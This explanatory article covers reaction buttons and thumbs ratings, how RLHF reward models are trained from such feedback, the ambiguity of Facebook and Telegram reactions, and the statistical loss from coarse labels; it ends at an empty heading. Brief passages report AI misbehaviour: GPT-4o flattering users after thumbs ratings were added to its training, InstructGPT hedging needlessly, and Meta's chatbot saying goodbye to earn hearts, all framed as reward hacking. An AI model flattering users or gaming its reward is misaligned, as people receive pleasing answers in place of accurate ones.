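# Coarse feedback categories and learning from human feedback

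## Reaction buttons and learning from human feedback

Many websites and AI products let people respond to what they see with a reaction, chosen from a short fixed menu of options such as a like, a heart, an angry face, or a thumbs up or down. Facebook introduced its like button in February 2009 and added Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry seven years later. Chatbots now commonly have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Companies count these reactions and also use them to train software.

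Suppose a user in the United States asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the cost of driving to her office from her taxable income. The chatbot correctly tells her that she can't, and she presses the thumbs-down button. She may have thought the answer was wrong because a colleague told her otherwise, or she may have believed it and disliked the news. The answer may have run to five paragraphs when she wanted one word, or it may have lectured her. She may also have pressed the button by accident.

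When a user rates a chatbot's response with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the company gets the conversation and one of two labels, but not the user's reason unless they typed it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a response in ChatGPT allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years and detaches it from the user's ID before using the feedback.

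In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) observed that a user's satisfaction need not match the quality of the response, and they tried to detect dissatisfaction from what users wrote. On their measure, random guessing would score 17.8% and a perfect detector 100%. Their models beat the random score by up to 15 points, so the text contains some information about dissatisfaction, but the models were still far from perfect.

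Asking users for their reasons helps more than inferring them from behaviour. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of AI-written overviews in web search, users gave a rating from one to five and ticked their reasons on a list. One user searched for "Conference poster layout", looked at the overview for 42.6 seconds, and then searched again in different words. The user ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank. Someone who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that the overview had missed the point, and one version of the study's model made the same inference.

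Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The correction is fair, but a chatbot that learned from it to make every recipe vegan would serve most people worse. The researchers had a language model sort the corrections and complaints in real conversations, and it judged that 47.9% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its judgments in a sample of 165. The researchers also simulated feedback at three levels of detail: how to fix the answer, what is wrong with it, and only that it is wrong. The tax user's thumb conveys less than even the least detailed of these, since she may not think the answer is wrong.

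### Recommenders and language models

Two kinds of system learn from such records. One is a recommender, which chooses which posts, videos or products to show. It estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or keep watching each candidate, and puts the candidates with the best predictions at the top. These observable behaviours are called engagement. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trace their work at Meta to this tradition of using clicks, views and likes as a proxy for what people prefer. These signals are noisy, but they are free and available in enormous quantities.

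A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can adjust one with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) so that it writes more of what people judged to be good. This training has far more room to find whatever earns approval than a recommender does, because the feedback changes the text itself, while a recommender can only reorder things that somebody has already made.

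### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents RLHF as a way to tackle problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and RLHF turns those judgements into a training target. It is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, along with others such as training on problems whose answers a program can check.

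The standard version comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. After its initial training on web text, a model continues a passage rather than answering it. When Lambert gave such a model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush and then went on to internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Ouyang and colleagues therefore first collected written examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

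The model then writes between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a paid contractor ranks them from best to worst. A ranking implies a comparison between every pair of answers, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

The next job is to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs a number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength and assumes that people prefer A to B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as exp(r), where r is the score, divide top and bottom by exp(r_A), and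 this comes out:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. If A is one point ahead, the formula gives 73%, and if it is two points ahead, 88%. Only the gap counts: adding ten to every score changes no prediction. (For that reason Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero, and they shifted the scores until the contractors' own model answers averaged zero.)

The training program fits the reward model by penalising bad predictions. For each pair, it computes the probability that the formula assigns to the contractor's choice and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scored the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below. The program then adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of chosen answers up and those of rejected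 answers down.

The resulting predictions are only moderately accurate. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings were not used in training, the models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error presumably comes from disagreement among people, which no single score per answer could reproduce.

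At this point the contractors drop out. The language model receives further prompts, about 31,000 of them and without any human labels, and writes an answer to each. The reward model scores the answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It does not maximise the score alone, though, but this:

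score − β × log(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If the new model is ten times as likely as the old one to write a given answer, the deduction is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) times β, a number that the engineers set. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm of this ratio equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so practitioners call the deduction a KL penalty. It is meant to keep the language model near its starting point. The reward model was trained on a limited set of answers, so its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. Without the penalty, the language model would drift towards text that the reward model overrates. Developers can also repeat the cycle with fresh rankings of the new model's answers.

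Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size to GPT-3's. Simple judgements of "better" and "worse" on tens of thousands of prompts were enough to change how a model behaves across a very wide range of tasks.

### When each answer has only a yes or a no

The buttons under a chatbot's answer produce no pairs. A user sees one answer and presses a thumb, or doesn't. Here developers can fit a simpler reward model, an ordinary yes/no classifier. It computes a score s for the conversation and the answer, and turns it into the probability of a positive label:

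p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the loss is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is large when the model's prediction is confident and wrong. The probability p comes from the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to one score instead of the difference between two.

Replacing rankings with single labels has drawbacks. Two answers in a ranking respond to the same prompt and have the same judge, so the effects of that prompt and judge largely cancel out. Single labels retain those effects. For example, people who have just said thank you may be more likely to press hearts than people with tax questions, whatever the chatbot writes. The zeros are also ambiguous. In Meta's reward model for heart reactions, Han and colleagues used zero for every reply that did not receive a heart, including replies that the user liked but did not react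 to.

### Annotators and users

Human feedback can come from very different people. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They gave the contractors detailed instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The contractors had to infer what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and skip prompts that were too unclear. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same group can therefore supply different sets of preferences, depending on its instructions.

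Ordinary users get no instructions or pay, and they choose whether to respond. But they know what they wanted, which a contractor can only guess. This is Han and colleagues' main argument for learning from users, since annotators' preferences are a substitute, chosen by researchers, for those of the people the product is for. The argument is good, and they acknowledge the drawbacks of user reactions, which are sparse, carry only a yes or a no, and are sometimes given in bad faith. Researchers can also ask a contractor to check a fact before ranking two answers, but the tax user probably won't check.

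In practice a company can use both. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that mix in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had begun to flatter people. The company still defends the ratings as often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That seems right, but a thumbs-down doesn't show what went wrong.

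### Reactions, preferences and values

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers want. Han and colleagues state that they optimise a practical substitute for user satisfaction rather than satisfaction itself. Proxies are unavoidable here, and they are harmless as long as they rise and fall with the real aim. Training can weaken that connection because it rewards anything that raises the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose.

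InstructGPT is a mild example. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. The contractors may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. A cruder example is Meta's chatbot, which began saying goodbye because farewells had tended to receive heart reactions.

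Reactions, preferences and values are different things. A reaction is an event in which someone presses a button at a particular moment. A preference is a comparison between at least two options. The tax user might have preferred a one-line "no" to the five paragraphs, but her reaction applies only to the five paragraphs and doesn't identify the answer she would rather have had. A value is something she cares about and would appeal to in defending her preferences, such as knowing the truth about what she owes. Values and preferences can conflict. She might well prefer a cheerful but false "yes" when she reads it, then regret that when the tax office writes to her.

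The word "value" can be confusing in this literature because, as Lambert points out, in reinforcement learning it means a numerical estimate of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. A button press reflects values even less directly than a contractor's ranking does.

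The tax user is irritated by the chatbot's answer and presses a button that roughly fits her reaction, or presses none. If she presses one, the company turns the press into a label. A ranking system or a reward model learns to predict labels of that kind, and the feed or the language model shifts towards output that is predicted to get good ones. People react to the new output, and their reactions become the next round of labels. Months later, after filing her tax return, she may think quite differently about the answer than she did when she pressed the button.

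## What people mean when they press a reaction

Most reaction menus, like the thumbs under a chatbot's answer, offer only a few choices. Their designers wanted buttons that millions of people would press, often on a small screen and without much thought. Facebook also wanted people in every country to understand each button the same way, which proved much harder.

### From stars to thumbs

YouTube used to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. A graph in its September 2009 post *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the overwhelming majority of videos had five stars and a few had one. The AppsLab's blog post *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009) compared the number of two-, three- and four-star ratings to a rounding error. YouTube's explanation was that great videos prompt people to act, while anything less leaves them indifferent. Viewers were using the stars as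 a seal of approval, and the company wondered whether thumbs up and thumbs down would work better. It later replaced the stars with like and dislike buttons.

Five stars give finer information than two buttons only if people use the stars in the middle. If YouTube was right, viewers who found a video mediocre usually left without rating it, so the company lost little information when it dropped the middle of the scale. The new thumb buttons didn't capture their opinions either, because an indifferent viewer has no more reason to press a thumb than a star.

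Netflix made the same switch in 2017. It had tested thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users the year before, and *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that thumbs led to 200% more ratings than stars. Netflix attributed the increase to what people thought their ratings were for, rather than to the smaller number of options. In a statement in Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings*, the company compared stars to product reviews, which people write partly to help others, and said that people who see thumbs know they are teaching the system their own tastes. Netflix's Cameron Johnson similarly said in Business Insider's *Netflix has replaced its 5-star rating system with 'thumbs up, thumbs down'* that people had little motivation to rate a film when they thought their rating would make little difference.

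Netflix also hoped to get people out of what it called critic mode. Someone in that mode might give five stars to a worthy documentary about famine and three to the sitcom she watches every night. Her ratings would be reasonable criticism, but they wouldn't reliably predict what she'll watch next.

The Netflix test changed both the number of options and what people thought a rating was for. The increase in ratings doesn't show how much each change contributed, or whether the recommendations got better.

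### How Facebook chose its reactions

Facebook had only one reaction button, "like", and pressing it can seem insensitive when a friend writes that his father has died. Julie Zhuo, who led product design there, said in Stanford eCorner's *Expanding Reactions on Facebook* (2016) that her team first surveyed users to check whether this bothered them. The users wanted to express a broader range of emotions as easily as they could press "like".

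The team then went through the comments and emoji-like stickers that people were already leaving on their friends' posts, and tested the most common ones. It also consulted Dacher Keltner, a Berkeley psychologist who had advised Pixar on the film *Inside Out*. Keltner recommended 20 to 25 reactions to cover emotions from fear to desire to relief, according to a *Wired* article excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science. That was too many for Facebook. *Facebook's 'like' button gets 'angry' and 'sad' as friends* (Jesdanun, 2016) points out that users would have had to flip through pages of emojis and decide between a full frown and a half frown. Zhuo told Jesdanun that even a generic happy face had confused some people.

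Facebook settled on Love, Haha, Wow, Sad and Angry, alongside Like. An earlier version, announced in October 2015 with a pilot in Ireland and Spain, also included Yay, which Facebook removed before the worldwide launch. Reports differ slightly on why. According to Business Insider's *You'll be able to use Facebook's new emoji*, the company called Yay "not universally understood". Sammi Krug, who led the Reactions team, said in Popular Science's *Facebook’s Long, Psychological Journey To Reactions* that people in some countries weren't using it. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Facebook narrowed range of human emotions down to six reactions* (2016) reports that testers rarely used Yay or another candidate, Confused. These accounts are compatible, since people seldom press a button they don't understand, but Yay may also have added little to Love and Haha.

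Users had asked for a dislike button for years. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook considered it too negative and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, feared it would make bullying easier. Jesdanun notes that a dislike on a post about a death could also be ambiguous, aimed at either the death or the call for sympathy. Social Media Today suspected a commercial motive as well, because Facebook wants people to stay on the site and unpleasant exchanges could drive them away.

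### The case for few options

The designers argue for a short menu mainly because it takes less effort to use. With six buttons instead of one, a user has to decide not only whether to react but also whether a post made her happy or made her laugh, or whether bad news makes her sad or angry. Fortune (2015) raised this as a possible drawback of Reactions, while noting that a quick emoji is still much easier than typing a comment on a phone and keeps Facebook's engagement high.

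Long menus also make the results harder to read. Facebook shows the total number of reactions to a post and its three most common kinds, which a user can read quickly. In *Happiness and Fear*, Wisniewski, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2020) contrast this with a popular post that has hundreds or thousands of assorted emojis and comments. They think having few options may make people more likely to respond, and they report the designers' view that a small set of emotions can work as a shared vocabulary across cultures.

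This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Netflix's test is confounded, and Facebook's experience shows only that a longer menu needn't deter people if the designers hide most of it. People were clicking Like more than a billion times a day, and Zhuo's team "didn't want to make that any harder", so the other five reactions appear only when someone holds down the Like button or hovers over it. In the test countries people used them more over time, but Like remained the most common choice.

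Love and Sad take a second or two longer to select than Like, so some people who press Like would have chosen another reaction if it had been just as quick. When a company compares the number of likes with the number of sad reactions, the difference partly reflects the layout of the buttons.

### One button, several meanings

Researchers were asking people about likes before Facebook added more reactions. *One Click, Many Meanings* (Hayes, Carr and Wohn, 2016) is one of a group of studies that asked people about such buttons through interviews, surveys and focus groups. According to Wisniewski and colleagues, it found that one-click responses had different meanings on different platforms and that different users interpreted them differently. Other studies they cite found that people used such buttons to bookmark things, maintain relationships and affirm one another. One person may like a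 recipe so that she can find it again, and another because her sister posted it, and neither needs to have an opinion of the recipe itself.

Wisniewski and colleagues wanted to know whether the new reactions had solved the problem. They analysed the top 1,500 comments under each of two public posts by Zuckerberg, one announcing the pilot in October 2015 and the other announcing the global launch in February 2016. They first tried sentiment-detection software, but abandoned it because it couldn't handle emotions about emotions. For example, it detected no anger when a commenter demanded a dislike button "plain and simple" instead of empathy and love. Two of the researchers therefore read each comment independently and recorded the commenter's attitude to Reactions, main emotion and reasons.

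Of the comments, 49% were favourable, 33% were unfavourable, and the rest were neutral or unclear. In 36% of the favourable comments, people preferred Reactions to a dislike button, often because they feared bullying, and in 27% they welcomed a way to show empathy. In 72% of the unfavourable comments, people complained that Facebook still hadn't provided a dislike button. People mentioned a dislike button in 861 comments before the launch and 443 after it, perhaps because many had wrongly assumed that Reactions would include one.

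Some commenters had noticed that the new buttons were ambiguous. One would have preferred "dislike" to "angry", as a less confrontational way to convey the same thing. Another noted that you can like a post and be angry and sad at the same time. The comment "I wish you could choose two reactions!" received 462 likes.

The researchers reached similar conclusions in their own assessment of the design. A Love under a sad post might express warmth towards the person who wrote it, or pleasure at their misfortune. Angry could express support for the person who wrote the post or hostility towards them. Wow can mean "that's great" or "that's horrible". Fear came up often in the comments but has no button.

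These are four experts' judgements about what a reaction could mean, and the study doesn't show how often people mean each thing. The comments are about the buttons, and nobody asked the commenters what they had meant when they pressed one. People who comment on such announcements may also feel more strongly than most users. Still, the study suggests that a single reaction is hard to interpret. The two readers could choose only one emotion per comment, just as Facebook's users could choose only one reaction, and they agreed only 66% of the time, even though they had whole sentences to go on instead of just an icon.

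Many of the ambiguities arise because people are usually angry at someone or sad about something, but the button records only the emotion. Suppose a woman posts that her landlord is evicting her, and a friend presses Angry. He is probably angry at the landlord, but he might be angry at her for not paying the rent, or sick of reading about housing. Jesdanun raised the same difficulty about a dislike button.

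Engineers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to deal with this when they tried to predict how posts would make people feel. In Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System*, the example is the sad reaction. Sometimes it simply expresses support, and sometimes it means that the post made the user sad and that she would rather never see anything like it again. A feed that wants to please these two users should treat them in opposite ways. At launch Facebook had treated them alike: according to DW's *Facebook's "reactions" go global* (2016), it initially took any reaction as a sign that the user wanted more of the same. (It later gave different reactions different weights.)

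Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues therefore added human judgements. Five annotators looked at each of nearly 820,000 posts and answered the question "How might someone feel after seeing the following post?" They could tick up to three answers from a list that included entertained, informed, inspired, touched and saddened. The list separated anger at informative or socially valuable content, such as a report of an injustice, from anger at content that is unhealthy and unproductive. The researchers thought that a feed might still show posts of the first kind but usually shouldn't show posts of the second. Facebook's Angry button doesn't distinguish between the two.

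The annotators judged how most people would feel, but Facebook wanted to predict the feelings of particular users. The researchers therefore assumed that a user had felt inspired if the annotators had called the post inspiring and the user had pressed Like or Love. They couldn't make the same assumption about sadness, fear and anger, because someone who likes an upsetting post hasn't necessarily been upset by it, so they left the human labels for those emotions out of the training data. The model learned from sad reactions but not from the annotators' judgements about which posts were saddening, so the annotation didn't help establish what a particular user's sad reaction meant.

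### Reactions as messages

The friend who pressed Angry under the eviction post was also sending a message. The woman and other people who come across the post can see who reacted and how. Wisniewski and colleagues describe one-click responses as a form of social grooming, through which people show that they are present and offer support. YouTube said in a 2009 post that rating a video was a way to "tell the world" that you love it. One commenter on that post valued ratings because they showed video makers who had watched, especially if the viewer was a popular channel that never left comments.

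When others can see their reactions, people have reasons to react, or not to, that have little to do with how the post made them feel. Someone may press Haha at his boss's joke, or Sad under a death notice because the family will see it and might notice if he didn't. If a friend's holiday photos bore him, the polite thing is to do nothing, so the count includes people who liked the photos and people who reacted out of politeness, but not those who were bored and stayed silent. Visible reactions should therefore be more positive than people's actual feelings about the posts.

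Tardelli, Alvisi and colleagues (2025), in *Emoji Reactions on Telegram*, looked for such a mismatch on a large scale. Telegram is a messaging service with public channels where subscribers can respond to messages with emojis that everyone can see. The researchers began with English-language channels with at least 5,000 subscribers and collected messages from 2024 with at least one reaction. Their dataset contained 647,879 messages about cryptocurrencies from 993 chats.

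A language model specialised for tweets classified each message as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers scored the reactions using a published list that rates emojis as +1, 0 or −1, then averaged the scores for each message, weighted by how often people had used each emoji. They counted an average of 0.2 or more as positive and −0.2 or less as negative. For example, ten reactions at +1 and five at −1 average 0.33, so the reactions count as positive overall even though a third of them are negative.

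Over 84% of the negative and neutral messages received positive reactions on this measure, and fewer than 0.3% of the negative messages received negative ones, so it would have been hard to tell bad news from good by the emojis alone. Messages that appealed to fear, or to the fear of missing out, also drew mainly positive reactions.

The researchers then had GPT-4o assign emotions to the reactions. Emojis that it classed as joy were almost always present. When the researchers removed them, the remaining reactions matched the emotion of the message better for about 6% of messages, compared with 1.27% when they removed sadness instead. They concluded that joyful emojis often obscure the tone of a message. This may be because the reactions GPT-4o classed as joy included agreement, gratitude, confidence and celebration when it labelled them more finely. The researchers suggest that a heart under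 a sad message may mean "I'm here for you". For most messages, however, removing the joyful emojis did not improve the match.

The number of reactions was no better as a sign of positive emotion. Emotionally neutral messages and strongly negative ones tended to get more reactions than others.

Tardelli and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers a single topic, whose enthusiasts may have their own habits, and that they hadn't checked the accuracy of their automatic classifiers on these messages. They also note that channel administrators can restrict which emojis are available and often choose a mostly positive set. If a channel doesn't offer a sad face, the lack of sad reactions isn't evidence of how subscribers felt.

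The study compared reactions with the tone of the message, not with the feelings of the reader. Suppose a channel warns its subscribers that a new coin is a scam. The classifier would probably call the warning negative, but a subscriber whom it saved from losing money would sensibly give it a thumbs up. Her reaction would not match the tone of the message, but it would accurately reflect her opinion of it. The study is therefore strong evidence against using reactions to label the tone of a text, at least in channels like these, but weaker evidence that reactions misrepresent people's attitudes. It also can't separate sincere approval from politeness or loyalty to the group.

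When users rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up or down, nobody is watching and no friend will be hurt by a low rating. Politeness and loyalty should therefore distort these ratings less than they distort reactions on Telegram, although users may still be polite to the chatbot out of habit.

### What reactions reveal in aggregate

Reactions nonetheless carry some information about emotion, and some researchers have used them successfully to detect it. Wisniewski and colleagues cite two examples. Tian and colleagues found a high correlation between the reactions to Facebook posts by popular news outlets and the emojis in the comments on those posts. Pool and Nissim used reactions to train an emotion detector that performed about as well as the usual approach of relying on lists of emotional words.

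Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues compared reactions with their annotators' answers. The correlation between the haha reaction and "entertained" was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.36 between the sad reaction and "saddened", and between 0.14 and 0.25 for the angry reaction and the two kinds of anger. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. That share is about 17% for haha, 13% for sad and at most 6% for angry, so the reactions evidently indicate humour better than anger.

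These links were strong enough to help predict how users would answer survey questions about whether a post suits their preferences. When the researchers fed what their model had learned into a second model that makes those predictions, it closed more than 8% of the gap between the second model's accuracy score and a perfect one. The first model had learned from reactions, comments, shares, other behaviour and human labels together, so the result doesn't show how much the reactions contributed.

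The Facebook results look much better than the Telegram ones, and the reaction menus may explain part of the difference. Facebook put Sad and Angry on every post, and a company can't remove the Angry button from its own posts. The studies also tested different things. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues compared reactions with how a reader might feel, which is closer to what a reaction expresses than the tone of the text is.

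Combining many people's reactions helps because individual quirks tend to cancel out. One accidental Haha and one sarcastic one hardly matter among ten thousand. But aggregation doesn't remove ambiguities that everyone shares. Suppose a report of an earthquake receives 1,000 sad reactions. The count would be the same whether 900 people were expressing sympathy and 100 wanted to see no more such reports, or 500 meant each, and another million reactions would not reveal the proportion. Facebook can quite safely conclude that the report was sad, but it needs other evidence to decide whether to show the next one to a particular person who pressed the button.

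## What is lost when a response becomes a label

When a company reduces a user's opinion to a thumbs up or thumbs down, it loses information, and collecting more labels can make up for only some of that loss.

### How much one label can hold

In information theory, the entropy of a label is the average surprise at learning which label it was. It sets an upper limit on how much the label can convey about anything else. If the possible labels have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

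H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely. A choice among six reactions that people use equally often has log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. In practice people favour some buttons. If Like took 80% of the presses on Facebook and the other five reactions took 4% each, the entropy would be only 1.19 bits, slightly more than that of an evenly split thumbs rating.

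Rare reactions hold much less information than evenly split thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If users press a heart on 0.1% of messages, which is about the rate for Meta's chatbot, the entropy is 0.011 bits per message. A heart provides about 10 bits when it appears, but 999 messages in 1,000 get none, and a missing heart is so predictable that it provides almost no information. It takes about 88 messages to match one evenly split thumbs rating. A company with ten million messages still has up to 114,000 bits, so sparse labels can be useful in bulk.

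A label usually conveys much less about the user's opinion than its entropy allows, because entropy also counts variation unrelated to that opinion. Suppose half the users are satisfied, and a fifth of each group press the wrong thumb by accident. The labels still split evenly, so each label has 1 bit of entropy but conveys only 0.28 bits about whether the user was satisfied.

Statisticians often look at correlations instead. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated what happens to a correlation when a researcher splits a graded measurement into "high" and "low". Suppose users' satisfaction follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.40 with how much they use the product the following month. The split multiplies the correlation by

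e = h / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of people on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut. At the median, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so e is 0.798. The correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.32, and the share of variation that satisfaction accounts for falls from 16% to 10%.

The loss grows as the cut moves away from the mean. The correlation is multiplied by 0.762 if the cut is half a standard deviation away and by 0.662 if it is a full one. For a heart button that only the most satisfied 0.1% of users press, the same formula gives a factor of 0.11, which would reduce a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.04.

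Cohen also expressed the loss as wasted data. If the true correlation is 0.30, a researcher needs 84 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, but 133 people after a median split, so the split is equivalent to discarding 38% of the cases. If the researcher splits the other variable too, for example by recording only whether users came back, the loss rises to 60%. These figures assume that both variables follow bell curves, and Cohen thought the losses in real data might be somewhat smaller.

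More labels therefore make a weakened correlation easier to detect, but they don't restore its size, because the shrinkage is systematic rather than random. A researcher who assumes a bell curve can correct for the shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by e, and Cohen notes that test designers routinely made such corrections before they had computers. So if satisfaction does follow a bell curve and the cut is in a known place, coarse labels aren't misleading and only require a larger sample, but often neither condition holds.

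### Likes and cut-offs

Suppose people press like whenever they value an answer at more than 5 out of 10. Ten users read answers A and B. All ten value A at 4. Two value B at 6, and the other eight value it at 0. B gets two likes and A gets none, although B's average value is 1.2 and A's is 4.

If the users were a little easier to please and pressed like for anything above 3, A would win ten likes to two, even though their opinions of the responses hadn't changed. With ten million users in the same proportions, the company would be extremely confident in whichever ranking the cut-off produced.

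Suppose we plot the share of users who value an answer above each possible level. For A, the share is 100% at every level up to 4 and then drops to zero. For B, it is 20% up to 6. When values can't be negative, the average equals the area under this curve, which is 100% × 4 = 4 for A and 20% × 6 = 1.2 for B. The number of likes gives the curve's height only at the cut-off, so the rest of the curve is lost. If A's curve were at least as high as B's everywhere, no common cut-off could put B ahead. Here the curves cross at 4, so which answer gets more likes depends on the cut-off.

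The likes would be more informative if users disagreed about when to press the button. Suppose each user's cut-off were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, regardless of what she thought of the answers. A user who valued A at 4 would have a 40% chance of liking it, so A would get likes from about 40% of users. B would get likes from 20% × 60% = 12%. These rates are proportional to the averages. But a company can't count on this, because it doesn't know its users' cut-offs, and people who are hard to please may also have different tastes.

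A menu with more levels reveals more points on the curve, but three or four levels may still be too few. Economists have debated this for surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, conclude that such answers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the same cut-offs between answers.

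Bond and Lang's 2016 draft of the paper has this example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier because it has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one. Its average will be higher whatever numbers a researcher assigns to the three categories, as long as the numbers go up in order. But each category covers a range, so two people who are "not too happy" may not be equally unhappy. Economists commonly deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. If the cut-offs between categories are at 0 and 1, the percentages determine both curves. Group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.59, while group B has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. B still has the higher average, but its curve is wider, and its unhappiest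 13% are less happy than A's unhappiest 13%.

Happiness has no natural unit, so the survey answers fit equally well if parts of the scale are stretched or squeezed, as long as the order stays the same. For example, suppose every level X is replaced by −exp(−2X). The step from −1 to 0 is then about seven times as large as the step from 0 to 1, so misery counts for more. The average is now about −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so A is now ahead. Bond and Lang prove that some stretch will always reverse the ranking if the two bell curves have different widths, and in large samples the estimated widths almost always differ. In the published paper, they reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with stretches they consider plausible.

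Other economists think the problem is less serious in practice. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, distinguish two ways to get a reversal. One is to change the spacing between categories. In the United States between 1973 and 2006, income per head rose while the shares of people answering "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell. With even spacing, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", though neither the fall nor the rise would be statistically significant. The other way is to assume differences among people who gave the same answer, as in the example of groups A and B. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when no change of spacing could produce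 them.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, argue that people use numerical scales of feeling in a roughly linear way. Using surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia for decades, they tested how well a single satisfaction score predicted whether people would move house, leave their partner, change jobs or go to hospital. They compared it with a set of variables including income, education and marital status. The satisfaction score was the better predictor in nine of twelve comparisons, often by a small margin. The chance that someone would leave their home, partner or job also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction.

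This is good evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that the points are evenly spaced, because nobody knows whether the urge to move house rises in proportion to unhappiness. If people's satisfaction scores and their behaviour were both distorted in the same way, the graph would still be straight. Bond and Lang had already made a similar point about test scores, which predict wages even though nobody thinks they measure achievement in equal units.

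Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to determine how much uneven spacing between response categories affects published findings. They ran experiments on how people use response scales and found only mild departures from even spacing. They then reproduced 73 wellbeing papers from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 25% of the results could change sign under some plausible spacing, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. Precise estimates were much less vulnerable to sign changes than imprecise ones. The relative sizes of effects were less reliable than their directions. For instance, the estimated income needed to make up for being unemployed varied substantially even under plausible spacings.

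That is moderately reassuring for researchers who use surveys to find out whether something makes people happier or unhappier. It is less reassuring for a company weighing a small pleasure for many users against a serious annoyance for a few, because the company needs to know the relative sizes of the two effects. Little of this reassurance applies to thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. With only two labels, changing the spacing between them cannot reverse a ranking, so the problem comes entirely from differences within a label. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such differences hardly mattered for life satisfaction, where scales typically have many points, but a yes/no button puts everyone from the mildly pleased to the delighted in the same category.

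### How strongly people care

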